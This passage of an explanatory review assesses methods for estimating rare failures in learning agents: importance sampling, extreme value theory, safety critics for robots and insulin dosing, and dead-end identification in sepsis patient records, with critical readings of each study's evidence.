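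Dietrich and colleagues limit this problem by mixing in ordinary runs. If half of the runs use the normal frequencies, no weight can exceed 2. They also derive an upper bound on the failure probability that holds for weighted runs, but it includes a term proportional to the largest possible weight. With 1,000 runs and 95% confidence, that term alone is 1.7%, far above the 0.3% bound from 1,000 ordinary runs without a failure. The term shrinks quickly with more runs, and in a simulated car-following task their bound approached the true risk faster than the binomial bound. The method seems worthwhile only when designers can do many runs.

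Choosing between actions is harder because a sampling scheme that works for one decision can perform very badly for another. Lam and Meesena describe a "curse of circularity", in which finding the best decision requires a good sampling scheme, and designing that scheme requires knowing the best decision. Icy runs are informative about cutting across but may reveal little about how parcels get scuffed on the way round, so each candidate action may need its own scheme.

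### Learning where the failures are

When failures are rare, there is little data for learning which conditions to make more common. Uesato and colleagues (2018) addressed this problem with a humanoid that, after 300,000 training runs, typically fell once in 110,000 runs. They trained a neural network to predict its falls, using data from earlier versions of the humanoid that fell much more often.

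The method sampled starting positions in proportion to their normal frequency times the square root of their predicted risk. A position with a 4% predicted risk was therefore sampled twice as often, relative to its normal frequency, as one with 1%. To estimate the robot's failure probability within a factor of three, 95% of the time, this method needed 15,000 runs, while counting failures in ordinary runs needed 510,000. In a driving simulator, the two approaches needed 750 and 11,000 runs. Wrong predictions don't bias the estimate, as long as no position where the agent can fail has a predicted risk of zero. But the reduction in runs depends on the final agent failing in much the same situations as its predecessors, and a failure that first appears late in training would be easy to miss.

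*Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model* (He, Tian and colleagues, 2026) applied a similar idea to a simulated four-legged robot on uneven ground. A run failed if the robot fell, hit something hard, got stuck or ran out of time. The initial policy failed in 3.58 runs per 10,000, or one in about 2,800, so observing 100 failures would take around 280,000 ordinary runs.

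The simulator used a learned risk score to choose the terrain. At each step it scored 10,000 possible bumps and dips and, if any scored high enough, picked the risky ones more often than normal. The initial policy failed at least 681 times in about 120,000 runs, compared with about 43 failures expected in as many runs on normal terrain. Each run's importance weight is the product of its steps' weights.

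Even so, similar policies remained hard to rank with this method. He and colleagues retrained the robot in six rounds, and at a fixed setting the estimates for the last four were between 2.43 and 2.62 failures per 10,000. Distinguishing even the highest of these from the lowest by plain counting would take about 11 million runs per version.

### Events as rare as one in a billion

*Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) took importance sampling much further, applying it to 319 rare events in the output of two small language models. A language model generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token is partly random. Estimating a probability of one in a billion with a relative error of 10% would take about 100 billion ordinary runs.

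Here the altered simulator is a copy of the language model, adjusted to produce the event more often. The estimator is the same as before. A text's weight is the product, over all its tokens, of the token's probability under the original model divided by its probability under the copy. Small differences therefore compound. If the copy makes each token of a 50-token text 10% less likely than the original does, the text has a weight of 194.

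Most of the events Yang and colleagues tested were appearances of a particular token, which is seldom a failure in itself. They chose these events because they could calculate the true probabilities another way and check the estimates against them. For 50-token texts and events with probabilities between one in 100 million and one in 10 million, about 1,100 weighted runs were enough to bring 95% of estimates within a factor of ten of the true probability, while counting would have needed about 92 million runs. The method was more than 800 times as efficient as counting, even including the computation needed to adjust the copy.

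An estimate accurate to within a factor of ten can show that a risk is far below a limit, but it can't distinguish a risk from one twice as large. The method can also miss a failure region, because the copy may learn only the easiest ways of producing the event. Yang and colleagues note that the weights they observe cannot prove that the copy covers the other ways. For real failures, there would usually be no independent calculation to reveal what the copy missed.

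### Losses larger than any observed

Counting and reweighting estimate how often failures happen. Estimating severity is a separate problem, because the worst loss in a set of trials is rarely the worst possible. Extreme value theory is a branch of statistics that extrapolates from the large losses in the data to larger ones.

Its central result concerns the amount by which losses exceed a high threshold u. For many kinds of loss, these excesses approximately follow a generalised Pareto distribution:

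P(loss > u + y, given loss > u) ≈ (1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ)

The scale σ describes the typical size of the excesses. The shape ξ describes how slowly the probability falls as losses get larger, and a higher ξ means a heavier tail.

Suppose the robot's designers simulate 1,000 collisions, of which 50 cause a loss above 200. They want the CVaR over the worst 0.1%, but only one collision in their data is that extreme. If the 50 excesses have a mean of 62.5 and a standard deviation of 80.7, matching these to the formula gives ξ = 0.2 and σ = 50. The estimate is then

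CVaR = u + σ/(1 − ξ) × [1 + (s^ξ − 1)/ξ]

where s is the share of losses above the threshold divided by the worst fraction of interest, here 5% / 0.1% = 50. The result is 633.

This figure depends heavily on the shape parameter ξ. With the same σ, it would be 446 if ξ were close to 0 and 1,071 if ξ were 0.4. An error of 0.2 in ξ is common with only 50 excesses, so the extrapolation gives a rough estimate of the worst losses.

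Pérez Mendoza and Godin (2026), in *Deep catastrophic-risk-aware reinforcement learning*, used this formula to train an agent that has sold an option on a share. After 63 trading days, the agent must pay any amount by which the share's price exceeds 140. The price starts at 100 and very occasionally jumps. Each day the agent decides how many shares to hold as protection. They trained two otherwise identical neural networks to minimise the average of the worst 0.1% of losses, one using the losses in the data directly and the other using the fitted tail.

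On 100,000 ordinary simulated price paths, the two networks performed almost identically, with largest losses of 50.1 and 48.8. But on 3,000 paths from the 0.1% of markets with the highest option payouts, the average loss was 17.5 for the network trained on the raw data and 10.0 for the one trained on the fitted tail, and the largest losses were 114 and 84. The network trained on the fitted tail kept its advantage as the amount of training data varied from 50,000 to 400,000 paths.

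The benefit is narrower than it appears from these numbers. In an earlier comparison over four training runs, the two methods reached a similar CVaR on validation data, although the method with the fitted tail reached it faster and more steadily. Pérez Mendoza and Godin also warn that the result on extreme markets does not imply an equal reduction in overall risk.

The method assumes that the simulated runs are independent, that the threshold is high enough for the Pareto formula to fit but low enough to leave sufficient data, and that ξ is below 0.5, so that the losses have a finite variance. The program tests the fit and uses the raw losses instead if it finds no acceptable threshold, but passing the test doesn't prove that the formula is right. The proof that the estimate converges to the true CVaR assumes an exact fit.

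*Extreme Risk Mitigation in Reinforcement Learning using Extreme Value Theory* (Somavaji NS, Wang and colleagues, 2023) fits a separate tail for each state and action, which is a closer match for an agent choosing between actions. Any such fit also assumes that larger losses arise in the same way as the observed ones. For example, data from a thousand collisions that dent the robot are of little use for estimating the risk of one that ruptures a forklift's fuel tank.

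### From the simulator to the yard

All of these methods measure the simulator's failure rate. More runs narrow the interval around that rate, even if the real-world rate is ten times higher. Importance weights correct only for the designers' deliberate changes, not for errors in the simulator.

Dietrich and colleagues reproduced this kind of error in their car-following task. They started with a set of speeds and distances from which a car braking at 8 metres per second squared should always stop in time. They then simulated braking at only 3 metres per second squared and found a region near the edge of the "safe" set where the car collided. At 5 metres per second, the weaker braking lengthens the stopping distance from 1.6 metres to 4.2.

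Physical trials avoid errors in the simulated physics, but they are slow, and reweighting them reduces the effective sample size. He and colleagues ran 50 trials in which a robot arm had to put a banana on a plate, choosing difficult starting positions more often. The estimated failure rate was 11.2% for the original policy, with a 95% interval from 6.2% to 16.7%, and 3.7% for their improved system, with an interval from 1.3% to 6.6%. Because the weights were uneven, the effective sample size was only 12.4. The estimates also refer to a pool of starting positions that, as He and colleagues point out, may not match those the robot would meet in use.

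A few real trials are therefore a weak check on a simulator. If the simulated risk of cutting across the yard is 0.05%, the designers would expect 50 clean crossings of the real yard. But 50 clean crossings exclude only risks above 5.8%, so the true risk could still be a hundred times the simulated one.

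## Experiments with learned risk predictors in simulators and robots

Designers can estimate risk by counting failures when they can set up the same situation repeatedly, but a robot in a busy yard seldom meets the same situation twice. A risk predictor, often called a safety critic, is a neural network that takes a state and a candidate action and outputs a risk score, usually between 0 and 1. It gives similar scores to similar inputs, so it can score actions in situations the robot has never encountered.

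### Labels and targets

Training starts with labels, usually 1 for a step that caused harm and 0 for any other. A simulator can supply these automatically, but on a real robot someone may have to mark the moment of failure by hand. These labels only teach the network to recognise a collision, so to predict one, it also has to connect the collision with the actions that led to it.

Most predictors do this with a bootstrapped target, a training target that includes the network's own estimate for the next step. It applies the recursion for failure probability to one recorded step at a time:

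target = c + (1 − c) × γ × Q(s′, a′)

Here c is the label, γ is a discount factor and Q(s′, a′) is the network's current score for the next state and action. Suppose the robot rolls off the kerb and meets a forklift, and the network's score for braking there is 0.10. With γ at 0.99, the target for rolling off the kerb is 0.099. The target is 1 if the robot collides at once and 0 if the way is clear. These three outcomes occur 10%, 1% and 89% of the time, as before, so the targets average 0.0199, close to the true risk of 2%.

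The alternative is to label each state by whether harm followed within a set number of steps. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields* (Ju, Peters and Arenz, 2026) uses this method for a simulated four-legged robot. Such labels don't inherit the network's errors, but they depend on everything that happened during those steps, including chance events.

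Failures are scarce in the training data. At a 2% risk, 1,000 crossings produce about 20 collisions, and a network that always predicts zero risk is right 98% of the time. Designers therefore often train the network on a higher share of failures than actually occurs. Ju and colleagues store unsafe examples separately and draw 80% of each training batch from them. They argue that this helps to keep the predictor calibrated, but without a correction it inflates the scores. If only 2% of states are unsafe, a network trained on such batches would give a state with a 2% risk a score of about 80%. The network can still rank actions correctly, but a 5% limit on its scores no longer corresponds to a 5% risk unless the designers convert the scores back.

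### A filter that removes its own evidence

Once the predictor controls a threshold filter, it also affects the data it learns from, so its overestimates of risk last longer than its underestimates. As with a robust shield, when the filter blocks a safe action, the robot never collects the data that would show the action is safe. But if the predictor scores a dangerous action as safe, the robot takes the action and eventually has a collision, which corrects the score.

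The opposite effect can occur as the policy improves and recent data contain fewer failures. A network trained mainly on those data can lose what it learned about danger, and its scores for dangerous actions may gradually fall until the filter allows them again. This is why Ju and colleagues keep their separate store of unsafe examples.

The records also have to show which action the robot actually took. If the robot's policy proposes crossing but the filter makes it wait, and no harm follows, that outcome should be recorded under waiting. Recording it under crossing would train the network to predict that crossing is safe.

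### The safety critics of 2020

Three papers from 2020 set the pattern for much of the later work. In *Learning to be Safe*, Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues (2020) trained the predictor in a separate phase where failures were tolerable, because a predictor needs examples of failure in its training data. The agent then learned a new task while the predictor filtered its actions.

Srinivasan and colleagues also found that old data can make the predictor overestimate risk. If the robot drove recklessly early in training, its records show careful moves followed by reckless ones, so even the careful moves look dangerous. They therefore trained the predictor on runs in which the filter was already active. As a result, the predictor's scores describe the risk with the filter on and would probably be too low with the filter off.

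In *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration*, Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues (2020) trained their predictor to overestimate risk. An extra term in training raises the predicted risk of actions that the current policy would choose and lowers that of actions already in the data, so unfamiliar actions look riskier. The agent samples up to 100 actions and takes the one with the lowest predicted risk, even if none is within the risk limit. The method cut failure rates by up to half compared with earlier methods. Bharadhwaj and colleagues point out that an agent cannot avoid failure entirely if it learns about failure only from its own failures.

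*Recovery RL* (2020) trained its predictor on previously recorded violations and added a second policy used only to steer the agent out of danger. It reports a trade-off between successes and violations 2 to 20 times better than that of earlier methods in simulation, and three times better on a physical robot.

### A value that depends on risk

*Action-Conditioned Risk Gating for Safety-Critical Control under Partial Observability* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses the risk score to decide how optimistic the agent should be about an action, as well as whether to allow it. The main application is insulin dosing, where the controller can't observe everything that matters, such as how much of a meal the patient has yet to digest. It relies on a summary of the last 24 minutes, including the glucose level and its trend, the previous dose and an estimate of the insulin still active. The predictor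 uses this summary to give each candidate dose a score ρ for the risk of a violation in the near future.

Five other networks estimate the value of each dose. The controller takes the highest estimate, Q⁺, and the lowest, Q⁻, and blends them:

value(a) = (1 − ρ) × Q⁺(a) + ρ × Q⁻(a)

If the delivery robot used this rule and its five networks' estimates of the value of cutting across ranged from 4 to 9, a risk score of 0.2 would give the action a value of 0.8 × 9 + 0.2 × 4 = 8. A risk score of 0.6 would give it a value of 6.

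A threshold filter then removes every action with a risk score above 0.25, and the controller takes the remaining action with the highest blended value. If none remains, it takes the action with the lowest risk score. During training, the controller also subtracts a penalty proportional to the risk score from the reward.

Liu and colleagues call the blend conservative, but combined with the filter it is mostly optimistic. An action that passes the filter has a risk score of at most 0.25, so the highest of the five estimates gets at least three quarters of the weight. This brings back the optimizer's curse. If the five networks' errors are independent and normally distributed, the blended value is on average 0.6 to 1.2 standard deviations too high. The blend also has no effect when the five networks agree, however high the risk score, because the gap between Q⁺ and Q⁻ measures their disagreement,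 not the severity of the harm.

The method depends heavily on the predictor. If the predictor underestimates the risk of a dose, that dose passes the filter and also gets a more optimistic value.

### Glucose control on virtual patients

Liu and colleagues tested the controller on ten simulated adults and ten simulated adolescents with diabetes. It trained on each patient for a month, choosing a dose every three minutes, and was tested over the next 14 days. The table shows the average share of time that glucose was in range, too low (below 70 mg/dL) or too high (above 180 mg/dL). PID is a standard feedback controller, PPO is an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm, and Safe-PPO is a version of PPO designed for safer dosing.

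| Controller | Adults: in range | Too low | Too high | Adolescents: in range | Too low | Too high |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk-gated | 82.0% | 4.2% | 13.8% | 71.6% | 11.2% | 17.2% |
| PID | 80.4% | 9.7% | 10.0% | 66.6% | 20.3% | 13.1% |
| PPO | 77.3% | 2.2% | 20.5% | 65.7% | 13.8% | 20.5% |
| Safe-PPO | 76.0% | 1.9% | 22.1% | 66.3% | 13.3% | 20.4% |

For adolescents, the risk-gated controller beat Safe-PPO on all three measures. For adults, it kept glucose in range for longer but let it fall too low more than twice as often. An adult would spend about 33 more minutes a day with low glucose and two fewer hours with high glucose than under Safe-PPO. Low glucose is usually the more urgent danger, so this may be a bad trade. Liu and colleagues rank the controllers by their average position on the three measures, which gives low and high glucose equal weight. Their controller ranks first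 for adults, although it was fourth of seven on time spent too low.

It is also unclear how much the learned predictor contributed to the result. Hand-written rules stopped insulin when glucose was clearly low or falling, and a rule-based teacher chose the doses early in training. Liu and colleagues varied several settings but did not report a test without these rules. They also tested the controller on the same patients it had trained on, using later days, and these patients ate four meals a day at about the same times. The results don't cover new patients or any harm during the month of training.

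### Why a correlation of 0.998 is not clinical accuracy

The predictor's scores had a correlation of 0.998 with a reference score, and the two agreed on whether the risk was above 0.25 in 98% of steps. But the reference came from the controller's own risk formula. The controller applies this formula to the glucose response it predicts for a dose, and Liu and colleagues calculated the reference by applying it to the response that actually occurred.

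The correlation therefore shows that the controller can predict glucose one step, or three minutes, ahead. If the formula rated a dangerous pattern as harmless, both scores would share the error and still agree. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the reference is not an independent clinical label. A calibration test would group the steps by score and count how often glucose fell too low soon afterwards. A score of 0.25 is also ambiguous, because Liu and colleagues define the score as the "likelihood or severity" of entering an unsafe region.

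In the same comparison, the predicted risk was above the filter's limit of 0.25 in 47.6% of steps. These scores appear to be for the chosen doses, because an actual response exists only for the dose the patient received. The controller should choose a dose above the limit only when every candidate is above it. If the scores are for the chosen doses, the fallback or the hand-written rules decided nearly half of the doses without using the blended value.

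### Navigation

The second test used two Safety Gym tasks, in which a simulated robot earns reward for moving around and incurs costs for unsafe behaviour. In the goal-reaching task, the risk-gated agent had a lower average cost than PPO (37 against 110) but also a lower reward (5.4 against 11.4). The same was true in the circling task, where its cost was 106 against 278 and its reward was 10.9 against 25.2.

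Liu and colleagues emphasise that their method had the highest ratio of reward to cost in both tasks, but this ratio is a poor measure of safety. PPO, which ignores costs, had the second-highest ratio of the 11 methods in both tasks, ahead of every other algorithm designed for safety. Several of those algorithms had lower costs than the risk-gated agent but earned little reward.

The baseline results are also weak evidence. Two baselines, TRPO-Lag and RCPO, have identical averages and standard deviations in both tasks, which suggests that they were the same runs or that someone made a copying error. Liu and colleagues generally ran each experiment three times with different random seeds. In the goal task, the CUP method had an average cost of 42 with a standard deviation of 23, so three runs are too few to show that the risk-gated agent's cost of 37 was really lower.

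### SEVI: rejecting actions for lack of evidence

A low risk score is unreliable if the predictor's training data included nothing like the current situation. *SEVI* (Shithil and Liu, 2026) therefore rejects an action if its risk score is too high or if too little evidence supports that score. A recovery policy then takes over until the proposed actions are acceptable again. This policy was trained on 150 to 200 recordings per task in which a person steered the robot away from a near-failure.

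The predictor uses the bootstrapped target above, but it outputs four numbers, m, ν, α and β. The first gives the risk score, after a conversion to the range from 0 to 1. The other three give the epistemic uncertainty:

uncertainty = β / (ν(α − 1))

Higher values of ν and α indicate more evidence, and higher values of β indicate more spread in the targets. Training penalizes strong evidence where the network's prediction is far from the target. On the real robot, one evaluation took 2.6 milliseconds, compared with 8.2 for five separate networks whose disagreement would also provide an estimate of uncertainty.

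Unlike counts of past visits, these numbers are predictions, so ν is not guaranteed to be low in an unfamiliar situation. Shithil and Liu checked this in one place where the robot's gripper tended to get stuck. They trained the predictor on 20, 100 or 200 recordings of this failure, and its uncertainty on 50 new recordings fell as the training data increased. This is encouraging but covers only one kind of failure.

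They set both thresholds for each task using 100 recorded runs, 50 successful and 50 failed. For inserting a USB connector, the thresholds were 0.65 for risk and 0.45 for uncertainty. This pair best separated safe from unsafe actions in runs of which half had failed, so the 0.65 does not mean that they accept a 65% risk of failure. Fifty failures are also too few to measure a detection rate precisely. If a threshold catches 41 of them, its true detection rate could be anywhere from 69% to 91%.

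The risk limit also determines how early the filter can react. The predictor discounts risk by 0.99 per step, so even a certain failure scores above the 0.65 limit only in the last 42 steps before it happens, or about four seconds at ten steps per second. If a failure becomes unavoidable earlier than that, the filter can prevent it only if the uncertainty limit is triggered in time.

### Results in simulation and on hardware

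Shithil and Liu tested SEVI on two simulated tasks, pulling the middle block out of a stack and placing a nut on a peg. They also tested it on USB insertion with a real robot arm. The table gives the average number of unsafe events during training and, for the USB task, the final success rate.

| Method | Blocks | Nut | USB | USB success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 270 | 450 | 56 | 71% |
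| Ordinary risk predictor | 220 | 358 | 35 | 68% |
| SEVI, risk limit only | 234 | 360 | 32 | 66% |
| SEVI, both limits | 154 | 310 | 15 | 83% |

The last three methods share the same recovery policy, so the comparison isolates the effect of the predictor and its limits. With the risk limit alone, SEVI did no better than an ordinary predictor. Adding the uncertainty limit cut unsafe events by 14% in the nut task and by about half in the USB task. Using only the uncertainty limit was worse than using only the risk limit, so each seems to catch failures that the other misses.

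The comparison may still exaggerate the benefit. Shithil and Liu chose the two limits as a pair, and in at least one hardware test they kept the risk limit unchanged when they removed the other. A filter with only a risk limit might have done better if that limit had been lower. They report that changing both limits by 20% altered success rates by less than 9%, but do not report how this affected unsafe events.

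The hardware result comes from three sessions of three hours for each method. The gap between 32 and 15 events is large compared with the variation between sessions (standard deviations of 5 and 4), so it is probably real for this robot and task. But 15 events in three hours is one every 12 minutes, and the count excludes the failures recorded beforehand to train the predictor.

Detection was weaker in unfamiliar conditions. When Shithil and Liu added distracting objects and rearranged the cables, the share of unsafe USB runs that SEVI detected fell from 82% to 57%, which was still the highest rate among the predictors they compared. Shithil and Liu make no formal guarantee of safety.

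### Scoring states or actions

If a predictor scores only states, the agent must predict the state each candidate action leads to before it can compare the actions. Ju and colleagues compared the two designs on a simulated four-legged robot. Their state-only version used the simulator's standard physics to predict the next state. On uneven ground with strong pushes, this prediction was sometimes badly wrong. In one run, the predicted next state had a safety score of about 0.5, while the state the robot actually reached scored close to 1, so the filter changed the robot's actions unnecessarily.

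The version that scored states and actions together avoided this step, and it kept the robot on its feet more often under strong pushes. The state-only version did better when large random errors often disturbed the robot's actions. Scoring actions directly seems better when the model of the environment is unreliable, but it isn't always more robust.

Ju and colleagues tried horizons of 1, 10, 25 and 50 steps, and found that 25 steps, or half a second, worked best overall. With 50 steps, the predictor was harder to train and often too cautious. They also compared their predictor with one modelled on an earlier system called SafeFall. On flat ground, theirs missed 8% of falls, while the SafeFall-based one missed 17%. It also gave 0.6 seconds of warning instead of 0.24, but raised more false alarms (7% against 2%). The reported accuracy of both predictors, about 62%, is hard to reconcile with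 error rates this low. All of these tests were in simulation.

### Remembering failures

Miao (2026), in *Learning From Failures*, stores the last steps of every run that ends in a fall or collision. When the agent has to act, it samples 5 or 10 candidate actions from its policy, looks up the worst failures that began in similar states, and scores each candidate:

score = distance from the remembered failures − λ × risk

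A network trained on failed runs gives each candidate action a risk score, which is higher when the remaining return was lower. These scores can rank candidates but don't give a probability of failure, because the training data includes no successful runs.

The method was meant to speed up learning, and Miao reports that it improved sample efficiency by an average of 33% over 12 combinations of algorithm and simulated robot, with a range of 2% to 62%. Its effect on safety is indirect. In one period of 100,000 training steps, a simulated humanoid's runs lasted 829 steps on average with the method and 431 without it, which means about 120 runs instead of 230 and so probably far fewer falls. A real two-legged robot trained with the method climbed a staircase in about seven seconds. Miao didn't test the standard method on the real robot because it had already performed poorly in a simulator,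 so the hardware trial shows only that the new policy can work.

### Scoring whole stretches of behaviour

A predictor can also score a longer stretch of behaviour, called an option, such as driving to the next junction. Ascari, Tamassia and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding*, define an option's safety as the average, over the ways it could unfold, of the product of its steps' safety probabilities. The training target is again bootstrapped:

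target = p × [β + (1 − β) × estimate for the rest of the option]

where p is the safety of the current step and β is the chance that the option ends after it. Instead of blocking options above a limit, the agent multiplies its probability of choosing each option by the option's safety score, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1.

This design avoids two of the training problems described above. Hand-written rules calculate p from the agent's sensors, so the predictor doesn't need a record of accidents. And because the behaviour within an option is fixed, data from an earlier, riskier policy don't make the option look worse than it is.

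Ascari and colleagues tested the method over ten seeds in a simulated city. On a map where the agent sometimes had to repeat its last move, it committed 75% fewer violations than an agent that checked only one step ahead, and 98% fewer when the predictor was trained in advance. Both agents learned to reach the goal almost optimally. However, the city was a grid of at most 43 × 43 cells, and the experiments assumed correct rules and perfect sensors. Errors in either would compound over the steps of an option. If the rules assign each step a 100% probability of being safe when the true probability is 99%, a 20-step option is also rated 100% safe, but its true probability of being safe is about 82%.

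## High-risk treatments found in patient records

Hospitals can't give patients dangerous doses at random to measure how many die, so an agent that estimates the risk of treatments has to learn from records of what doctors did and what happened to the patients. Researchers call this offline reinforcement learning. The agent never acts during training, so it can't correct a wrong estimate by trying the treatment.

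Much of this research concerns sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The candidate actions are usually doses of intravenous fluid and of vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure by narrowing the blood vessels. Both treatments can save or harm a patient, and guidelines leave much of the dosing to the doctor.

### Dead-ends and treatment security

Fatemi, Killian and colleagues (2021) argue in *Medical Dead-ends and Learning to Identify High-risk States and Treatments* that hospital records are too limited to reveal the best treatment but may still show which treatments to avoid. They define a dead-end as a state from which the patient will die whatever treatment they receive. Under their rule, treatment security, if a treatment leads to a dead-end or death at the next step with probability at least λ, the policy should choose it with probability at most 1 − λ. For example,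 if a treatment has an 80% chance of leading to one of these outcomes, the policy should choose it no more than 20% of the time.

Nobody can apply this rule directly, because the records don't label dead-ends. A patient who died might have lived under a different treatment. Fatemi and colleagues get round this with a value function. The agent receives −1 if the patient dies and 0 otherwise, without discounting, and the value Q_D(s, a) assumes the best possible treatment after a. It is therefore minus the lowest achievable probability of death, which has three parts:

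−Q_D(s, a) = F + P + M

F is the chance of death at the next step and P is the chance of entering a dead-end. M is the chance that neither happens but the patient still dies later, despite the best available care. Since M can't be negative,

1 + Q_D(s, a) = 1 − (F + P + M) ≤ 1 − (F + P)

A policy therefore obeys the security rule if it chooses each treatment with a probability of at most 1 + Q_D, which is the patient's highest achievable chance of survival after that treatment. This does not require identifying dead-ends.

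Suppose a patient has three possible treatments:

| Treatment | Death at next step (F) | Dead-end (P) | Later death despite best care (M) | Lowest risk of death | Most it may be chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0% | 5% | 5% | 10% | 90% |
| B | 5% | 15% | 10% | 30% | 70% |
| C | 20% | 60% | 10% | 90% | 10% |

A policy that chooses each treatment a third of the time would have to cut C to 10%. But the rule also stops a policy from always choosing A, the safest option. If all three treatments carried an 80% risk, the limits would add up to only 60%, so no policy could obey them. The limits seem more useful as warnings about single treatments than as a complete policy, and Fatemi and colleagues use them that way.

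They train two neural networks. The D-network estimates Q_D. The R-network learns from a reward of +1 for recovery and estimates Q_R, the highest achievable chance of recovery. Every stay in their data ends in death or recovery, so with exact values Q_R would equal 1 + Q_D and the second network would be redundant. Because the networks make errors, a treatment is flagged only if both estimates cross their thresholds. A red flag requires an estimated risk of death of at least 25% and an estimated chance of recovery of at most 75%. A yellow flag requires a risk of at least 15% and a chance of recovery of at most 85%.

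A patient's state gets a flag if the median values across all treatments cross the thresholds. In the example, B and C would get red flags. The state would also get one because B is the median, even though A carries only a 10% risk. Fatemi and colleagues prefer the median to the best value because the best of many uncertain estimates is likely to be an error. They also warn against treating a red flag as a true dead-end, and a 25% risk is far from certain death.

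### Flags in the sepsis records

Fatemi and colleagues used the records of 19,611 intensive care patients with sepsis, of whom 1,881 died. They averaged 44 measurements over four-hour steps and divided treatment into 25 options by combining five levels of fluid with five of vasopressor. The table covers the fifth of patients kept out of training and shows how often the treatment they received had a red flag.

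| Hours before the record ends | Patients who died | Survivors |
|---|---|---|
| 48 | 2.7% | 0.7% |
| 24 | 12.2% | 0.6% |
| 8 | 13.4% | 0.6% |
| 4 | 20.1% | 0.5% |

At any one time, the red flags raised few false alarms but also detected few of the dying patients. Even four hours before the end, about four in five dying patients had no red flag on their treatment. The test set contained 282 deaths, so the 2.7% at 48 hours is at most seven patients.

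A red flag measures the risk that remains after a treatment, whether or not the treatment caused it. The flags therefore don't establish Fatemi and colleagues' claim that 12% of the treatments given to dying patients reduced their chances of survival. At 24 hours, the median treatment had a red flag for 10.6% of the patients who died, almost as often as the treatment they received, so most of the risk probably came from their condition.

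The gap between the treatment given and the safer alternatives is more informative. Fatemi and colleagues examined 151 test patients whose first red or yellow flag came after at least 24 hours. Of these patients, 74 died. Estimated values began to fall 4 to 8 hours before the flag. Around the time of the flag, the treatments given had much lower estimated values than the five most secure of the 25 options, even for patients who recovered. The optimizer's curse may account for some of this gap, since the estimates are noisy.

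### Earlier warnings and more false alarms

*Risk Sensitive Dead-end Identification in Safety-Critical Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Killian, Parbhoo and Ghassemi, 2023) estimates the whole distribution of returns for each treatment and compares its CVaR, the average over the worst fraction α of outcomes, with the thresholds. CVaR is never above the ordinary average, so the security rule still holds and flags tend to come earlier.

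If the estimates were perfect, lowering α would have the same effect as lowering the threshold on the ordinary risk of death. The only possible returns in the D-network's problem are −1 and 0, so a treatment with a risk of death p has a CVaR of −p/α, down to a minimum of −1. It would therefore reach the threshold of −0.5 when p was α/2, which is a 50% risk if α is 100% and a 5% risk if α is 10%.

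Killian and colleagues trained both methods on a newer set of records covering 6,188 patients, at hourly steps. They also added a penalty to their own method that keeps it from overrating treatments that are missing from the data. It raised flags 10 hours earlier on average than the original method. The cost appears in how many of the 1,237 test patients ever got a flag:

| Method | Deaths flagged | Survivors flagged | Flagged patients who died |
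|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 41% | 11% | 37% |
| CVaR, α = 100% | 58% | 16% | 36% |
| CVaR, α = 50% | 77% | 34% | 26% |
| CVaR, α = 10% | 91% | 70% | 17% |
| CVaR, α = 5% | 95% | 80% | 16% |

The last column is calculated from the 167 deaths and 1,070 survivors in the test set. Of all test patients, 13.5% died, so a flag at an α of 5% is hardly more informative than being in the unit. Some flagged survivors may have been in danger until treatment worked, so some of those flags may have been correct. Even so, staff would probably learn to ignore an alarm that went off for four in five survivors.

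The 10-hour lead comes partly from flagging more people, since the two methods had different false-alarm rates. A fairer comparison is the chance that a method ranks a random patient who died as riskier than a random survivor. This was 0.79 for the new method and 0.66 for the original. Adding only the penalty to the original method raised this chance to 0.77, so modelling the full distribution added little more.

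### When a treatment looks dangerous because of who received it

The main objection to all of these estimates is that doctors give stronger treatment to sicker patients. Suppose 1,000 patients receive a high or a low dose of a drug:

| Dose | Severe cases | Mild cases | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 120 of 400 died (30%) | 4 of 100 died (4%) | 124 of 500 died (25%) |
| Low | 40 of 100 died (40%) | 20 of 400 died (5%) | 60 of 500 died (12%) |

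Patients on the high dose died twice as often overall, although the high dose had the lower death rate among both mild and severe cases. The overall comparison is confounded by severity, because doctors gave the high dose more often to sicker patients. An agent that knows how severe each case is can correct for this by comparing patients whose cases are equally severe. If the doctor judged severity from something missing from the records, such as how the patient looked, more data of the same kind won't remove the confounding.

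*Offline reinforcement learning with uncertainty for treatment strategies in sepsis* (2021) reports that patients in septic shock, the most severe form of sepsis, received the most fluid. Most of them had also received vasopressors in the past four hours, compared with a small fraction of other sepsis patients.

The error can also make an unusual treatment look safe. According to a 2019 critique by Jeter and colleagues, summarised in *How Consistent are Clinicians?* (2024), doctors' usual treatments for the sickest patients have low estimated values because many of those patients die, while rare treatments have high but noisy values. An agent looking for the highest value may then pick a rare and dangerous treatment. *Intelligent Reasoning Cues* (2026) reports that critics found early sepsis models gave nonsensical advice and systematically under-treated the most severe cases. In *Understanding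 the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2019), a reply to Jeter and colleagues, the developers of one such model, the AI Clinician, conceded that it could have learned some incorrect decisions and was not ready for clinical use.

Fatemi and colleagues found that doses of fluid and vasopressor rose sharply just as the estimated values fell, and they suggest that the choice of treatment may have helped push patients into dead-ends. But doctors may equally have raised the doses because the patients were getting worse. The data are averaged over four-hour steps, so they can't show whether the higher doses or the decline came first within a step.

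End-of-life decisions cause a similar problem, because a death that follows a decision to stop treatment is weak evidence that no treatment could have worked. Fatemi and colleagues count a death from the last point in the record, including when staff disconnected life support or the patient asked to stop treatment. They cite one patient's notes as confirming a dead-end, but those notes mention a possible move to comfort care alone.

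### Replies to the objection

Fatemi and colleagues reply that survivors and non-survivors had similar estimated values and similar scores on a standard measure of organ failure before their first flag. They take this to rule out an inherent difference between the groups. This check is useful, but the groups are similar partly by construction, because a patient whose values were already very low would have been flagged earlier. Similar scores also don't rule out unrecorded differences.

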